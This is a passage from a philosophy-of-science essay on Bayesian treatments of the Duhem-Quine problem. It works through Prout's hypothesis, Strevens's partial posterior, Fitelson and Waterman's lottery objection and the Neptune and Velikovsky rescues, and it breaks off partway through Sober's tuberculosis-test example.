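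Dorling used the same two priors for the moon and got a similar outcome, but for a different reason. His r was 1/50. Here r is 1, because if Prout is wrong, an accurate measurement is as likely to yield 35.83 as an inaccurate one. With r at 1 and nothing else in its favour, T would have dropped to 0.78. The rest of its protection comes from t in Jeffrey's formula, which here is 0.02/0.01, or 2:

o'(T) = 9 × 2 / (1 + 1 × 1.5) = 7.2, a probability of 0.878

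The last column of the table shows how much the result depends on that 2. If the likelihood is 0.002 instead of 0.02, t is 0.2 and the odds on T fall to 0.72, a probability of 0.42. A ends at 0.35, so T has lost more probability than A, although the priors have not changed. A chemist might have assigned this lower likelihood if he knew that the usual impurities made chlorine seem too heavy. Saying that the measurement could be wrong would not have helped him much, because the error had to be in the right direction and of about the right size.

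The likelihood could also have been above 0.025, in which case the odds on Prout's hypothesis would go up. A chemist who expected only small errors could reasonably have regarded 35.83 as a near miss and mild support for Prout.

### How robust the result is

Howson and Urbach also tried a prior of 0.7 for T, which gives posteriors of 0.65 for T and 0.21 for A. *The Duhem Problem* reports that they concluded the result is robust. The result does survive that change, but it also depends on the prior for A. With a prior of 0.9 for T and the original likelihoods, T ends up more probable than A only if the prior for A is below about 0.95 (odds of 18 to 1). A chemist who gave A a prior of 0.99 would end with posteriors of 0.15 for Prout's hypothesis and 0.84 for the measurements.

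Something like this happened to Jean Stas, a Belgian chemist who spent many years measuring atomic weights. Stas wrote that he had begun with "an almost absolute confidence" in Prout's principle. As he grew more confident in his measurements, he came to regard the principle as an illusion.

*The Duhem Problem* uses Stas to argue that a prior of 0.9 for Prout's hypothesis was too high, since chemists on the Continent had always been sceptical. By his own account, though, Stas started out as a believer. The 0.9 also represents the confidence of Prout's supporters, so the existence of sceptics doesn't show it is wrong.

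A better objection to the thesis is that Prout got his whole numbers from the same kinds of measurement that his followers then blamed. Measurements good enough to suggest the hypothesis should also have been good enough to count against it. This challenges the independence of T and A. Part of the answer is that A can be about chlorine alone. The gap between 35.83 and 36 is about half a percent, and a method can reveal a rough pattern without being that accurate. But a chemist who concludes that the chlorine figure is wrong has some reason to doubt other figures obtained in the same way, including those that agreed with Prout. The calculation leaves out this indirect loss of support for T, so 0.878 is probably too high.

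Howson and Urbach took the fit between their calculation and the chemists' behaviour as evidence that the Bayesian model is "essentially correct". Mayo replies that being able to reconstruct an episode is not evidence of this. She is right about this example, because the same model would have fitted the opposite behaviour if A had been given a probability of 0.99.

### What isotopes revealed

Prout's hypothesis was false, though nobody at the time could have known why. Many elements are mixtures of isotopes, atoms that are chemically almost identical but differ in mass. About three quarters of chlorine atoms have a mass close to 35, and nearly all the rest have a mass close to 37. The average is 35.45, the modern figure in the Linda Hall Library's account of Prout. Prout had still noticed a real pattern, because each isotope's mass is close to a whole number.

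Prout's followers were right that 35.83 was inaccurate, but better measurements moved the figure further from 36. T and A were both false, and the calculation gives that combination a probability of only about 0.05.

This does not show that the chemists were irrational. They could not separate isotopes by chemical methods and had no reason to suspect that a pure sample of an element contained atoms of different weights. *The Duhem Problem* criticises Howson and Urbach for calling Prout's hypothesis "more likely to be true than false" even though it turned out to be false. But the phrase describes what the chemists had reason to believe. Someone who assigns claims a probability of 0.878 expects about one in eight of them to be false, so one false claim does not show that the probability was too high. A chemist who had rejected the hypothesis in 1815 because he disliked Prout would have been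 irrational, even though he was right that it was false.

### Where opinions may start

Howson and Urbach are subjective Bayesians, or personalists. They hold that scientists bring their own priors, and that probability theory governs only how each scientist's opinions fit together and change. According to Hermann's (2013) thesis on their book, they think any attempt to restrict a scientist's choice of priors is illusory, because the supposedly objective criteria would themselves be arbitrary.

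The most familiar criterion of this sort is the principle of indifference, which gives equal probability to possibilities that one has no reason to distinguish. Stirk (1997), in an article that shares the book's main title, *Scientific Reasoning*, shows that the resulting probabilities depend on how the possibilities are described. Suppose a box contains white and coloured balls. The principle gives a probability of 1/2 that the first ball drawn is white. If someone describes the same balls as white, red and blue, the probability becomes 1/3. Prout's hypothesis has the same problem. Its prior is 1/2 if the alternatives are that it is true or false, but 1/4 if they are that atomic weights come in whole units of hydrogen, in halves, in quarters or in no fixed unit. A personalist does not have to treat either list of alternatives as neutral.

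The usual argument that opinions must at least obey the rules of probability involves bets. *Bayes, Bayes' Theorem, Bayesian Approach to Philosophy of Science* gives the example of someone who is 80% confident that a hypothesis is true and also 80% confident that it is false. This person should think it fair to pay $8 for a bet that returns $10 if the hypothesis is true, and $8 for another that returns $10 if it is false. Taking both costs $16 and returns $10 whatever happens. This certain loss matters mainly as a sign that the two opinions conflict. Critics object that nobody has to accept bets just because they seem fair, but the opinions conflict whether or not anyone bets.

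So personalism does forbid some reactions to the chlorine figure. Once a chemist accepts the figure, T and A cannot both be true, so their probabilities can add up to at most 1. Prout's followers started with 0.9 for T and 0.6 for A, which add up to 1.5, so they could not keep both opinions. Their own likelihoods determined how much each had to change.

Howson and Urbach compare Bayesian reasoning to deductive logic, which shows what follows from a set of premises but not whether the premises are true. Urbach and Howson (1991), in *Bayesian reasoning in science*, say that Bayesian reasoning has "a sound foundation in logic". On this comparison, a calculation is no more subjective for starting from one's own priors than a proof is for starting from one's own premises.

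Two chemists could both give Prout's hypothesis a prior probability of 0.9 and agree on every likelihood, while one gives A 0.6 and the other gives it 0.99. After the chlorine result, the first would blame the measurements and the second would blame Prout's hypothesis. Both would have reasoned correctly. They disagree only about how far to trust the measurements, so neither can use the result to show that the other is mistaken. The strongest case for personalism is that it allows for honest disagreement among people who have the same evidence, without implying that all responses to it are equally good.

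The two chemists also agree that Prout is wrong if the measurements are accurate, so more careful measurements of chlorine would tend to bring them together. *The Duhem Problem* objects that scientists could reach agreement just as quickly by discussing the evidence, without any Bayesian calculation. They often could, but the calculation shows which disagreements matter. Raising the probability of T from 0.7 to 0.9 leaves the blame on the measurements, while raising the probability of A from 0.6 to 0.99 shifts it to Prout's hypothesis.

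*The Conversion of Subjective Bayesian, Colin Howson (2017)* quotes Howson's later judgement that the theory, as a foundation for a logic of confirmation, "must be accounted a failure". His reason was the problem of old evidence. If a scientist already knows a result, its probability is 1, so it cannot raise or lower the probability of a theory, yet scientists often count known facts for or against a new theory. Prout, for example, already knew Thomson's figure when he wrote. The likelihoods of 0.01 and 0.02 therefore have to describe what a chemist would have expected without knowing the figure, and it is not obvious how to work that out.

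### When an ad hoc hypothesis is acceptable

One could accuse Prout's followers of an ad hoc move, because they blamed the measurements to save his hypothesis. Many philosophers consider an auxiliary assumption inferior if it was introduced only to rescue a theory. Howson and Urbach call this idea "badly flawed" in a passage quoted by Alan Forrester in *Howson and Urbach vs Popper* (2018). They point out that astronomers proposed Neptune purely to save Newton's theory and then found the planet.

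Forrester replies that this is no argument against Karl Popper, the philosopher best known for the view that science advances by refuting theories. Popper accepted a new auxiliary if it made the whole system easier to test, and positing Neptune did, since astronomers could look for it. Forrester is right about Popper, but in the same passage Howson and Urbach acknowledge that their opponents do not condemn a hypothesis just because someone proposed it to deal with an anomaly. They disagree with those opponents about what else the hypothesis needs.

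Howson and Urbach require A', the assumption that replaces A, to be credible in the light of everything known, including the result that contradicted the prediction. The theory T and A' together cannot be more probable than A' alone, so a theory that survives only with the help of an incredible assumption is itself incredible. Strevens has since criticised this standard, but it explains two kinds of case that Popper's rule handles badly. A chemist could claim that a jealous colleague had swapped his samples, which is easy to test but usually silly. Or he could suggest that his assistant misread a scale on a day for which no records survive, which nobody can test but which may well be true.

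The standard is also stricter than the chlorine calculation might suggest. After the result, the probability that A is false is about 0.93, but that covers every possible fault in the methods or the chemicals. A chemist who blames one particular impurity can claim only that explanation's share of the 0.93. Prout's own correction met this standard fairly well, because he could point to similar errors in similar experiments on other gases.

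Later defenders changed the core hypothesis instead. Stas describes a proposal that atomic weights are multiples of 1, 0.5 or 0.25 times hydrogen's. With quarter units, every measurement falls within 0.125 of a permitted value, so the revised hypothesis rules out much less than Prout's did. This counts against it under Popper's rule, and also in the Bayesian calculation, through the likelihoods. If the four permitted values in each unit are equally likely under the hypothesis, a match with any one supports it only a quarter as much as if it had predicted that value alone.

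## Strevens: the blame that comes from the refutation alone

Dorling, Howson and Urbach all judge the damage to T by how probable T is once E is observed. Strevens (2001), in *The Bayesian Treatment of Auxiliary Hypotheses*, argues that this probability cannot settle Duhem's problem, because E can affect T in two ways. E refutes the combination of T and A, and it may also bear on T for reasons unrelated to the refutation.

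Strevens imagines a scientist called Newstein, who has asserted both T and E. When experimenters observe E, they learn that T and A cannot both be true, which counts against T. But they also learn that Newstein was right about E, which makes him more believable about T. If they respect Newstein enough, T can end up more probable than before. T still bears its share of the blame for the failed prediction in that case, but the support from Newstein's increased credibility outweighs it.

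Bayes' rule can be written so that the two effects stay apart. Let P(A|T) be the probability of A if T is true. Then:

o(T given E) = o(T) × (1 − P(A|T)) × P(E if T is true and A is false) / P(E if T is false)

The factor 1 − P(A|T) is the effect of the refutation, because T can now be true only if A is false. The fraction at the end is the rest of E's effect on T. Suppose that T starts with a probability of 0.9 and P(A|T) is 0.6. The refutation lowers the odds on T from 9 to 3.6, a probability of 0.78. If Newstein's word makes the fraction equal to 3, the odds rise to 10.8, a probability of 0.92.

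Dorling's lunar case and Howson and Urbach's chlorine case each start with a probability of 0.9 for the core hypothesis and 0.6 for the auxiliary, so the refutation alone lowers the probability of each core hypothesis to 0.78. The fraction at the end then raises the probability of Newton's theory to 0.897 and that of Prout's hypothesis to 0.878.

Strevens also argues that the standard treatment begs the question against supporters of the Quine-Duhem thesis, who deny that there is any principled way to say how strongly a result counts against T alone. A Bayesian who starts with the probabilities of E if T is true and if T is false has already assumed that such a way exists. In *Notes on Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, Strevens (2012) adds that pointing out that every hypothesis will end up with some posterior does little to solve the problem. That is true whatever the priors are, so it doesn't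 explain when T should keep or lose its standing.

### The partial posterior

To isolate the effect of the refutation, Strevens works out what the probability of T would become if E did nothing except show that T and A are not both true. He calls this the partial posterior, Q(T). It is the prior probability that T is true and A is false, divided by the prior probability that T and A are not both true.

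T survives only where A is false, which has a prior probability of P(T) × (1 − P(A|T)). The refutation removes the combination of T and A, which had a probability of P(A|T) × P(T), so what survives adds up to 1 minus that. Therefore:

Q(T) = P(T) × (1 − P(A|T)) / (1 − P(A|T) × P(T))

With P(T) at 0.9 and P(A|T) at 0.6, Q(T) is 0.36 / 0.46, or about 0.78. The same reasoning applies to A, with T and A exchanged. If T and A are independent, so that P(A) is also 0.6, Q(A) is 0.06 / 0.46, or about 0.13. Dorling's formulas gave the same figures for r at 1.

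The formula gives the division of blame the two properties Strevens wants. First, T always loses some probability, unless it was already certain or A had no chance of being true alongside it. Second, T keeps a larger fraction of its probability when its prior is higher and a smaller fraction when A is more probable. The table gives Q(T) for a range of values.

| Prior of T | Q(T) if the auxiliary is at 0.3 | Q(T) if it is at 0.6 | Q(T) if it is at 0.9 |
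|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.19 |
| 0.9 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.47 |

How much T's prior protects it depends on how one measures the loss. If the auxiliary has a prior of 0.6, a T that starts at 0.9 keeps 87% of its probability, while a T that starts at 0.5 keeps only 57%. But the odds on T fall to 40% of their original value in both cases, so T's prior gives it no protection when the loss is measured in odds, as Dorling preferred.

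The comparison between T and A does not have this ambiguity. Subtracting Q(T) from P(T) shows that each hypothesis loses percentage points in proportion to its prior probability of being false. In the example, T had a 0.1 chance of being false and A had a 0.4 chance. T loses 12 points and A loses 47, four times as many. Strevens calls this a Matthew effect, after the verse in the Gospel of Matthew about taking away what little the poor man has.

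He admits it is a platitude that when two assumptions lead to a mistake, the one people were less sure of is more likely to be the false one. He thinks it was still worth deriving, because Quine and others had made even this seem doubtful. He aims only to show that blame divides sensibly as long as scientists' priors satisfy some reasonable assumptions, not to work out which priors they ought to have.

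### Why T and A are seldom independent

Dorling thought that careful wording could make the auxiliary independent of the core hypothesis in any realistic example. Strevens thinks the assumption of independence is convenient but usually false. Suppose physicists have tested T for years with the same apparatus, and A is the assumption that the apparatus works. If T and A were independent, discovering that the apparatus had never worked would not change anyone's confidence in T. But most of the evidence for T came from that apparatus, so confidence in T should drop.

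T and A may not be independent even though T is an abstract theory and A is about a particular piece of equipment. Strevens grants that two such different claims might be independent before anyone has collected evidence, though he doubts even that for theories of gravity and arrangements of the planets. Once scientists have used A to test T, a successful prediction from the two together supports both, and their probabilities become linked.

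The link can matter a great deal when T and A are both well supported. Suppose each has a probability of 0.9. If they are independent, the refutation lowers the probability of T to 0.47. But suppose T owes much of its support to the apparatus, so that learning the apparatus was faulty would lower the probability of T to 0.45. Then P(A|T) is 0.95 and Q(T) is only 0.31. T loses more probability in this case because blaming the apparatus also means giving up the support T had from earlier successes.

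Strevens's formula can handle such cases because it contains P(A|T) rather than P(A). Strictly, therefore, his conclusions are about the probability of the auxiliary if T is true. To read them as conclusions about trust in the auxiliary, he has to assume that P(A|T) and P(A) rise and fall more or less together. The probability axioms alone don't guarantee this, so he relies on the shared history of T and A to make it plausible.

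Strevens needs less support from history than he suggests when people are nearly sure of the core hypothesis. If T has probability 0.9 and A has probability 0.6, P(A|T) must lie between 0.56 and 0.67, because T's 0.1 chance of being false is too small to let P(A|T) differ much from P(A). Q(T) is then between 0.75 and 0.80, however T and A are related.

Dorling's lunar example survives this objection fairly well, because most of the evidence for Newton's theory did not depend on the assumption about tides. The chlorine example fares worse, since Prout's hypothesis had come from similar measurements.

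### When the partial posterior is close to the real one

A scientist who observes E learns more than that T and A are not both true, and has to take all of it into account. So Q(T) is a useful guide to belief only when it is close to the ordinary posterior. Strevens argues that the two are close in a common type of case, where A is an assumption about experimental conditions, such as that the instruments worked or that nothing interfered.

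In such a case, T implies nothing definite about E without A. Newton's theory does not determine where Uranus should be without a list of the other bodies pulling on it. An unexpected position therefore counts against the theory only by showing that the theory and the accepted list of bodies are not both correct. If E has no other bearing on T, learning E has the same effect on T's probability as learning that T and A are not both true.

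The fraction at the end of the odds formula must equal exactly 1, which means that E must be as probable if T is true and A is false as it is if T is false. Gershman, who uses Strevens's formula to explain why ordinary beliefs often survive contrary evidence, makes the stronger assumption that E is certain on every combination except the one it refutes. Strevens's formula also holds when E is very improbable on all the surviving combinations, as long as it is equally improbable whether T is true or false.

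Even this weaker requirement is hard to meet. The chlorine example fails it, though it would seem to qualify because A there is about the methods and the chemicals. Howson and Urbach's likelihoods of 0.02 and 0.01 make the fraction 2, so the odds on Prout's hypothesis after E were twice what Q(T) would give.

The argument also barely covers the case in which T is false and A is true. In that case the instruments work, and a rival theory may have definite implications for E. Dorling's r measures this, and for the moon he put it at 1/50, far from the value of 1 that would make the partial posterior exact. Branden Fitelson and Andrew Waterman have attacked the approximation on similar grounds, and Strevens replied with a theorem in 2005.

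Strevens concedes in a footnote to the *Notes* that judging informally that E affects T only through the refutation is somewhat circular, because someone who can trace so well how evidence affects individual hypotheses seems to have solved Duhem's problem already. He refers readers to the 2001 paper for a more careful statement of the assumption.

### Results that fall short of a refutation

Many experiments don't refute anything outright. T and A may together give a result a probability of 5% instead of zero, or the result itself may be uncertain. Strevens handles these cases with Jeffrey conditionalization, Richard Jeffrey's rule for evidence that changes the probability of a claim without settling whether it is true.

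Here the claim is that T and A are both true. Suppose that a result changes its probability to N. If T and A are both true, T is certain, and if they are not, the probability of T is Q(T). Jeffrey's rule leaves these two conditional figures alone and weights them by the new probabilities:

new P(T) = N + (1 − N) × Q(T)

If N is zero, the combination of T and A has been refuted and the formula reduces to Q(T). Otherwise, T becomes more probable if N has risen and less probable if it has fallen. Strevens points out that Bayesian reasoning does not guarantee this in general. Without his assumption that E matters only through the combination, a successful prediction from T and A could make T less probable.

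In the table, T has a prior of 0.6, and A is either an auxiliary that people trust or one that they doubt. A success is a result that is four times as probable when T and A are both true as when at least one is false. A setback is a result that is a quarter as probable when both are true as when at least one is false.

| Probability of A if T is true | T after a success | T after a setback | T after a refutation |
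|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| 0.3 | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.51 |

Every result counts for more when the auxiliary is trusted. With the doubtful auxiliary, even an outright refutation lowers T's probability by only nine points, but a success also raises it less. So a scientist who wants strong support for a theory has to test it with instruments reliable enough that a failure would seriously lower its probability. It is inconsistent to treat an apparatus as reliable when it yields a success and as dubious when it yields a failure.

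### Glorious and desperate rescues

After a failed prediction, defenders of T usually replace A with a new auxiliary, A', that fits the result. Strevens calls this a glorious rescue if T keeps nearly all of its probability and A' becomes probable. It is a desperate rescue if T loses much of its probability and A' gains little.

Strevens's example of glory is Neptune. His example of desperation, borrowed from Howson and Urbach, is *Worlds in Collision*, in which the psychiatrist Immanuel Velikovsky explained biblical miracles such as the parting of the Red Sea by giant comets passing close to the Earth. Such comets would have caused upheavals all over the planet, so there ought to be far more reports of these events than there are. Velikovsky answered that the events had been so terrible that humanity repressed the memory.

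Howson and Urbach require A' to be credible in the light of everything known, including E. Strevens thinks this leaves the important part unexplained, which is why Neptune became credible and collective amnesia did not. Prior plausibility doesn't explain the difference, because rescuing Newton's theory required a planet in a very particular orbit, and nobody would have expected to find one there before Adams and Le Verrier did their calculations. Being self-serving doesn't explain it either, since both auxiliaries were proposed to save a theory.

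His explanation starts from the hypotheses in place before the rescue. Newton's theory had a probability very close to 1, while the assumption that astronomers already knew all the relevant bodies was probable but far from certain. If we give them illustrative probabilities of 0.99 and 0.8 and treat them as independent, the refutation lowers the probability of Newton's theory to 0.95 and that of the assumption to 0.04. In Velikovsky's case, the theory was much less probable than the auxiliary assumption. If his comets have a probability of 0.001 and the absence of collective amnesia has a probability of 0.99, the refutation reduces the odds on the comets by a factor of 100 and leaves the probability of amnesia at about 0.01.

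The modest prior for A in the Uranus case is easy to defend. The thesis *Popper, Refutation and 'Avoidance' of Refutation* describes the absence of other influences on Uranus as "merely a convenient assumption", because astronomers knew so little about the region beyond it. A also combined several assumptions, and Krajnović (2016), in *The contrivance of Neptune*, lists the ones that astronomers questioned first. Alexis Bouvard, who had compiled the tables of the planet's motion, blamed inaccurate old observations, but soon the new observations did not fit the tables either. Others proposed a collision with a comet, a medium that slowed Uranus down, or a massive moon. The data excluded each of these, which left an unseen planet or a different law of gravity.

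Astronomers may not all have been nearly certain of Newton's theory. Le Verrier never doubted it, according to Krajnović. But *Dark Energy, Paradigm Shifts, and the Role of Evidence* (Lahav and Massimi, 2014) reports that Friedrich Wilhelm Bessel considered a departure from Newton's law to explain the anomaly in the 1820s, and that astronomers had tested and dropped the idea by the 1840s. George Airy, the Astronomer Royal, was open to gravity working somewhat differently so far from the Sun, according to *John Couch Adams* (2020). An astronomer who gave Newton's theory and A a probability of 0.8 each would, by Strevens's formula, have ended with both at 0.44, so proposing Neptune would not at first have been a glorious rescue for him.

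Airy, by contrast, was persuaded by how much the planet explained, which Q(T) leaves out. He had found that Uranus was at the wrong distance from the Sun as well as in the wrong direction, and he regarded explaining the error in distance as the crucial test of any proposed planet. He asked Adams whether his planet explained it, but Adams did not reply. In June 1846 he asked Le Verrier, who answered at once. The answer impressed Airy so much that he arranged for the Cambridge observatory to start looking for the planet.

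Strevens does bring it in to explain why Neptune became so probable. When A's probability falls sharply, the lost probability goes to the alternatives. Most of them explain the irregularities no better than A does, so nearly all of it goes to the few that do. Suppose that a planet in a suitable orbit had a prior of only 0.001 and would be certain to produce the irregularities. Suppose also that the other ways for A to be false had a total prior of 0.199 and would produce them one time in 10,000. The planet then accounts for 98% of the cases in which A is false and the irregularities appear. If Newton's theory keeps its probability of 0.95, the planet's probability rises from 0.001 to about 0.93.

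The priors of T and A explain only one of the two parts of a glorious rescue. Strevens's formula explains why Newton's theory survived, but the rise in the probability of the Neptune hypothesis depends on likelihoods. An auxiliary that only explained away the failure, such as an unspecified disturbance, would have gained much less probability.

Strevens supports his account with John Herschel's remark that astronomers had felt the new planet's movements "with a certainty hardly inferior to ocular demonstration". *Neptune Discovered* (2012) dates the remark to 10 September 1846, thirteen days before anyone recognised the planet through a telescope. But a moment earlier Herschel had spoken only of "the probable prospect" of another planet. He also knew that Adams and Le Verrier had separately calculated almost the same position, a coincidence that the historian of science Whewell called striking.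 Their agreement made a calculation error unlikely, but it was weaker evidence for the planet than it looked, because both men relied on Newton's theory and much the same observations.

Other astronomers were less confident. Krajnović notes that Le Verrier's June paper was praised but did not persuade observers to search for the planet, apart from the secretive effort at Cambridge. Johann Encke, who directed the Berlin observatory where Neptune was found, had a low opinion of the theory. A probability of 0.93 may describe Herschel's confidence, but it is too high for the profession as a whole.

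Strevens does not conclude that Velikovsky was irrational. Velikovsky may have been much more confident in his comet hypothesis than in the reliability of humanity's memory. With priors of 0.95 for the hypothesis and 0.3 for memory, he could still have given the hypothesis a probability of 0.93 after the prediction failed. Personalism again permits such priors. The weak point is the 0.3, because Velikovsky would have needed to hold that prior before he noticed that the reports were missing.

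*On Not Counting the Cost (2014)* distinguishes the cases differently, arguing that a rescue damages T when T needs an auxiliary that was improbable given T, while the denial of T needs no such auxiliary. Someone who rejects Velikovsky's comets can explain the missing reports without any unusual assumption, because on that view there was nothing to report. But someone who rejected Newton's theory still had to find a law of gravity that disturbed Uranus in just the observed way. This diagnosis does not require Newton's theory to have had a prior probability near 1, so it fits Airy as well as Le Verrier. It is also closer to Dorling's account, since it depends on how well T's rivals account for the result.

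A rescue can be glorious by Strevens's definition and still be mistaken. When Le Verrier proposed Vulcan, Newton's theory was at least as well supported as it had been in 1846, and another unseen planet was plausible. Gershman notes that many astronomers reported seeing Vulcan. The definition depends on what people had reason to believe at the time, so astronomers could not have used it to detect the mistake.

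Strevens's example of an undecided case is dark matter. Current theories of gravity correctly predict how galaxies move only if about 90% of the mass of a typical galaxy is matter that nobody can see. Most physicists prefer to assume that this matter exists, but Mordehai Milgrom proposed changing the law of gravity for very small accelerations instead. Strevens regarded neither response as clearly right, though he noted in 2006 that new evidence seemed to favour dark matter. Lahav and Massimi thought in 2014 that it would be hard to decide between the two until someone detected the matter directly.

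## Do prior probabilities alone decide who is blamed?

Strevens's formula for the partial posterior contains only prior probabilities, but Dorling had concluded in 1982 that the priors matter much less than how well the alternatives explain the result. Both used Bayes' rule, so their disagreement must come from what they assumed about the evidence, E. A dispute over Strevens's formula between 2005 and 2007 was largely about that assumption.

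### A lottery with eleven tickets

Strevens assumes that learning E affects T just as learning "T and A are not both true" would. In *Bayesian Confirmation and Auxiliary Hypotheses Revisited* (2005), Branden Fitelson and Andrew Waterman argued that this assumption is much stronger than it looks. They proved that if it holds for both T and A, the comparison between them depends only on their priors.

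The reason takes only a little algebra. After the refutation, T can be true only where A is false, which has a prior probability of P(T) − P(T and A). In the same way, A is left with P(A) − P(T and A). The refutation takes the same amount from each hypothesis, and rescaling then divides both remainders by the same total:

Q(T) − Q(A) = (P(T) − P(A)) / (1 − P(T and A))

The hypothesis with the higher prior also has the higher posterior, and the gap between the two widens. If the priors are 0.9 and 0.6 and the hypotheses are independent, the gap grows from 0.3 to 0.65. The formula also holds if T and A are not independent. But the only fact about E that it uses is that E refutes the pair, and Fitelson and Waterman thought that this oversimplified Duhem's problem.

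The assumption is demanding because it can hold exactly for both hypotheses only if all three surviving combinations make E equally probable. Fitelson and Waterman illustrate what can happen otherwise with a lottery of eleven equally likely tickets. The table shows how many tickets make each combination true and how many of those are among the seven that make up E.

| Combination | Tickets | Tickets in E |
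|---|---|---|
| T true, A true | 2 | 0 |
| T true, A false | 4 | 3 |
| T false, A true | 4 | 4 |
| T false, A false | 1 | 0 |

Six tickets make T true and six make A true, so each has a prior of 6/11, or about 0.55. Someone who learned only that T and A were not both true would have nine tickets left, four that make T true and four that make A true. The partial posterior is therefore 4/9, or about 0.44, for each.

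Someone who learns E has seven tickets left. T is true on three of them, so its probability falls to 3/7, or 0.43. A is true on the other four, so its probability rises to 4/7, or 0.57. E refutes the pair but makes A more probable than before. The equal priors cannot explain the different outcomes for T and A. They differ because E includes all four tickets on which only A is true, but only three of the four on which only T is true. If E had included that fourth T ticket as well, both hypotheses would have ended at 1/2.

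### How close is close enough?

Strevens had claimed only that his assumption is approximately true in a common type of case, so a case in which it fails does not refute him. In his reply, also published in 2005, he clarified "approximately" by measuring closeness by ratio, and he gave a theorem that if the relevant likelihoods are close in ratio, the partial posterior is close to the real one.

Bayes' rule shows why the ratio is the right thing to look at:

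P(T given E) / Q(T) = P(E if T is true and A is false) / P(E if T and A are not both true)

If the two likelihoods on the right are 0.002 and 0.001, they differ by only 0.001, but T's real posterior is twice its partial posterior, Q(T). If they are 0.9 and 0.8, they differ by a hundred times as much, but the real posterior is only an eighth higher than Q(T).

In the lottery, the ratio is 27/28 for T and 9/7 for A. So Q(T) is nearly right but Q(A) is far off, and Strevens can fairly say that the lottery is not the kind of case he had in mind.

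The moon example is harder to set aside, because A there is an assumption about background conditions. With Dorling's figures, the ratio is 1.15 for Newton's theory and 0.023 for the assumption that tidal friction is negligible. Strevens's approximation gives Newton's theory a partial posterior of 0.78, fairly close to the actual posterior of 0.897. But it gives the tidal assumption 0.13, more than forty times the actual 0.003.

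It does better for Newton's theory because that theory, combined with a false A, accounts for most of the probability that survives the refutation. The likelihood in the denominator is an average over the surviving combinations, so it cannot be far below the likelihood for this one. Strevens's formula is also useful without the approximation. If no rival combination makes E more probable than T does without A, the denominator cannot exceed the numerator. The priors then set a minimum, Q(T), for T's real posterior, which may be well above it.

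In *Comparative Bayesian Confirmation and the Quine-Duhem Problem* (2007), Fitelson and Waterman granted that Strevens's reply was useful on the whole, but held that it did not properly address their most important worries. Their remaining objection is about measures of confirmation, the formulas for how strongly evidence counts for or against a hypothesis. Solving Duhem's problem requires comparing how heavily E counts against T with how heavily it counts against A. Two good approximations can still rank the hypotheses wrongly, especially if T and A have nearly equal prior probabilities, as they do in the lottery. The ranking may also depend on which measure one uses.

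### Strevens's formula is Dorling's with r at 1

How much this objection matters in practice depends on r, Dorling's measure of how well the rivals to T explain E when A is true. To see this, it helps to put Strevens's formula in the same form as Dorling's. If T and A are independent, P(A|T) is just P(A), and:

Q(T) = P(T) × P(not-A) / (1 − P(A) × P(T))

1 − Q(T) = P(not-T) / (1 − P(A) × P(T))

Dividing the first line by the second gives the odds:

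o'(T) = P(not-A) × o(T)

Dorling's formula divides o(T) by 1 + r × o(A). If r is 1, the divisor is 1 + o(A), which equals 1 / P(not-A), so the two formulas are the same. By symmetry, both also give o'(A) = P(not-T) × o(A).

Strevens's formula therefore describes the case in which T's rivals, combined with A, explain the result as well as a failure of A would. Dorling's general formula covers that case and the others, provided that T and A are independent and that, if A is false, T explains the result exactly as well as its rivals do. Strevens's formula has the advantage when T and A are linked by their history, because it doesn't require independence.

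The next table varies r for two scientists. One gives T a prior of 0.9 and A a prior of 0.6, and the other gives T 0.6 and A 0.9. Dorling worked out the cases in the first row. The other rows are new calculations using his formulas.

| r | T after E (priors: T 0.9, A 0.6) | A after E (priors: T 0.9, A 0.6) | T after E (priors: T 0.6, A 0.9) | A after E (priors: T 0.6, A 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
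| 0.02 | 0.897 | 0.003 | 0.560 | 0.067 |
| 0.167 | 0.878 | 0.024 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| 0.5 | 0.837 | 0.070 | 0.214 | 0.643 |
| 1 | 0.783 | 0.130 | 0.130 | 0.783 |

Prior probabilities alone do not decide who is blamed, because swapping them reverses the outcome only when the rivals explain the result well enough. The rivals do so in the bottom row, where swapping the priors swaps the posteriors. In the top row, both scientists end up considering A much less probable than T, although the second had trusted A far more than T.

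For the second scientist, T and A end up equally probable when r equals the prior odds on T divided by the prior odds on A, which is 1.5/9, or about 0.17. T therefore falls behind A if its rivals explain E more than a sixth as well as a failure of A would. For the first scientist, the threshold is 6, so the rivals would have to explain E more than six times as well as a failure of A would. A high prior protects T here mainly by raising this threshold.

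The second scientist also needs to know r fairly accurately. If r is 0.1, T ends up more probable than A, at 0.44 to 0.26, but if r is 0.3, A ends up more probable, at 0.52 to 0.29. Few people could tell which value is right by considering rival theories, including the ones nobody has thought of. In a case like this, it may be unclear which hypothesis to blame.

### Which hypothesis lost more?

The second scientist's case with r at 0.3 also shows why Fitelson and Waterman's question about measures matters. T falls from 0.6 to 0.29 and A from 0.9 to 0.52. A loses 38 percentage points and T only 31, so A takes more of the blame by that measure. But T loses more as a proportion, since it keeps only 48% of its probability while A keeps 58%. A again loses more in odds, Dorling's preferred measure, because its odds fall to 12% of their earlier value and T's fall to 27%. Even so, A remains more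 probable than T.

The value of r at which the answer changes depends on how T and A are compared. The values below use the same priors of 0.6 and 0.9 and the same formulas.

| Question | T does worse if r is above |
|---|---|
| Which ends up less probable? | 0.17 |
| Which keeps the smaller fraction of its probability? | 0.25 |
| Which loses more percentage points? | 0.36 |
| Which keeps the smaller fraction of its odds? | 0.47 |

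All four agree below 0.17 and above 0.47, ranges that include both Dorling's lunar case and a crucial experiment. Between those values, two people can agree on every probability and still disagree about which hypothesis the result counted against more, but only because they mean different things by "blame".

The final probabilities matter most to someone deciding what to rely on next. The change in odds seems better for judging how much this particular result contributed, because the final probabilities also reflect what people believed beforehand. If E does no more than refute the pair, as Strevens assumes, this difference doesn't show, because the hypothesis with the lower prior does worse by all four measures.

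Elliott Sober's *Likelihood, Model Selection, and the Duhem-Quine Problem* (2004) gives an example in which the two senses of blame differ even more. A man called Newman takes a tuberculosis test, and nobody knows whether the kit came from a company in Madison or one in Middleton. Let T be the claim that Newman does not have tuberculosis and A the claim that the kit came from Madison. If both are true, a negative result is 99.8% probable, but the result is positive.

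| | Positive result if the kit is from Madison | Positive result if the kit is from Middleton |
|---|---|---|
| Newman has tuberculosis | 0.997 | 0.990 |
| Newman does not have tuberculosis | 0.002 | 0.005 |

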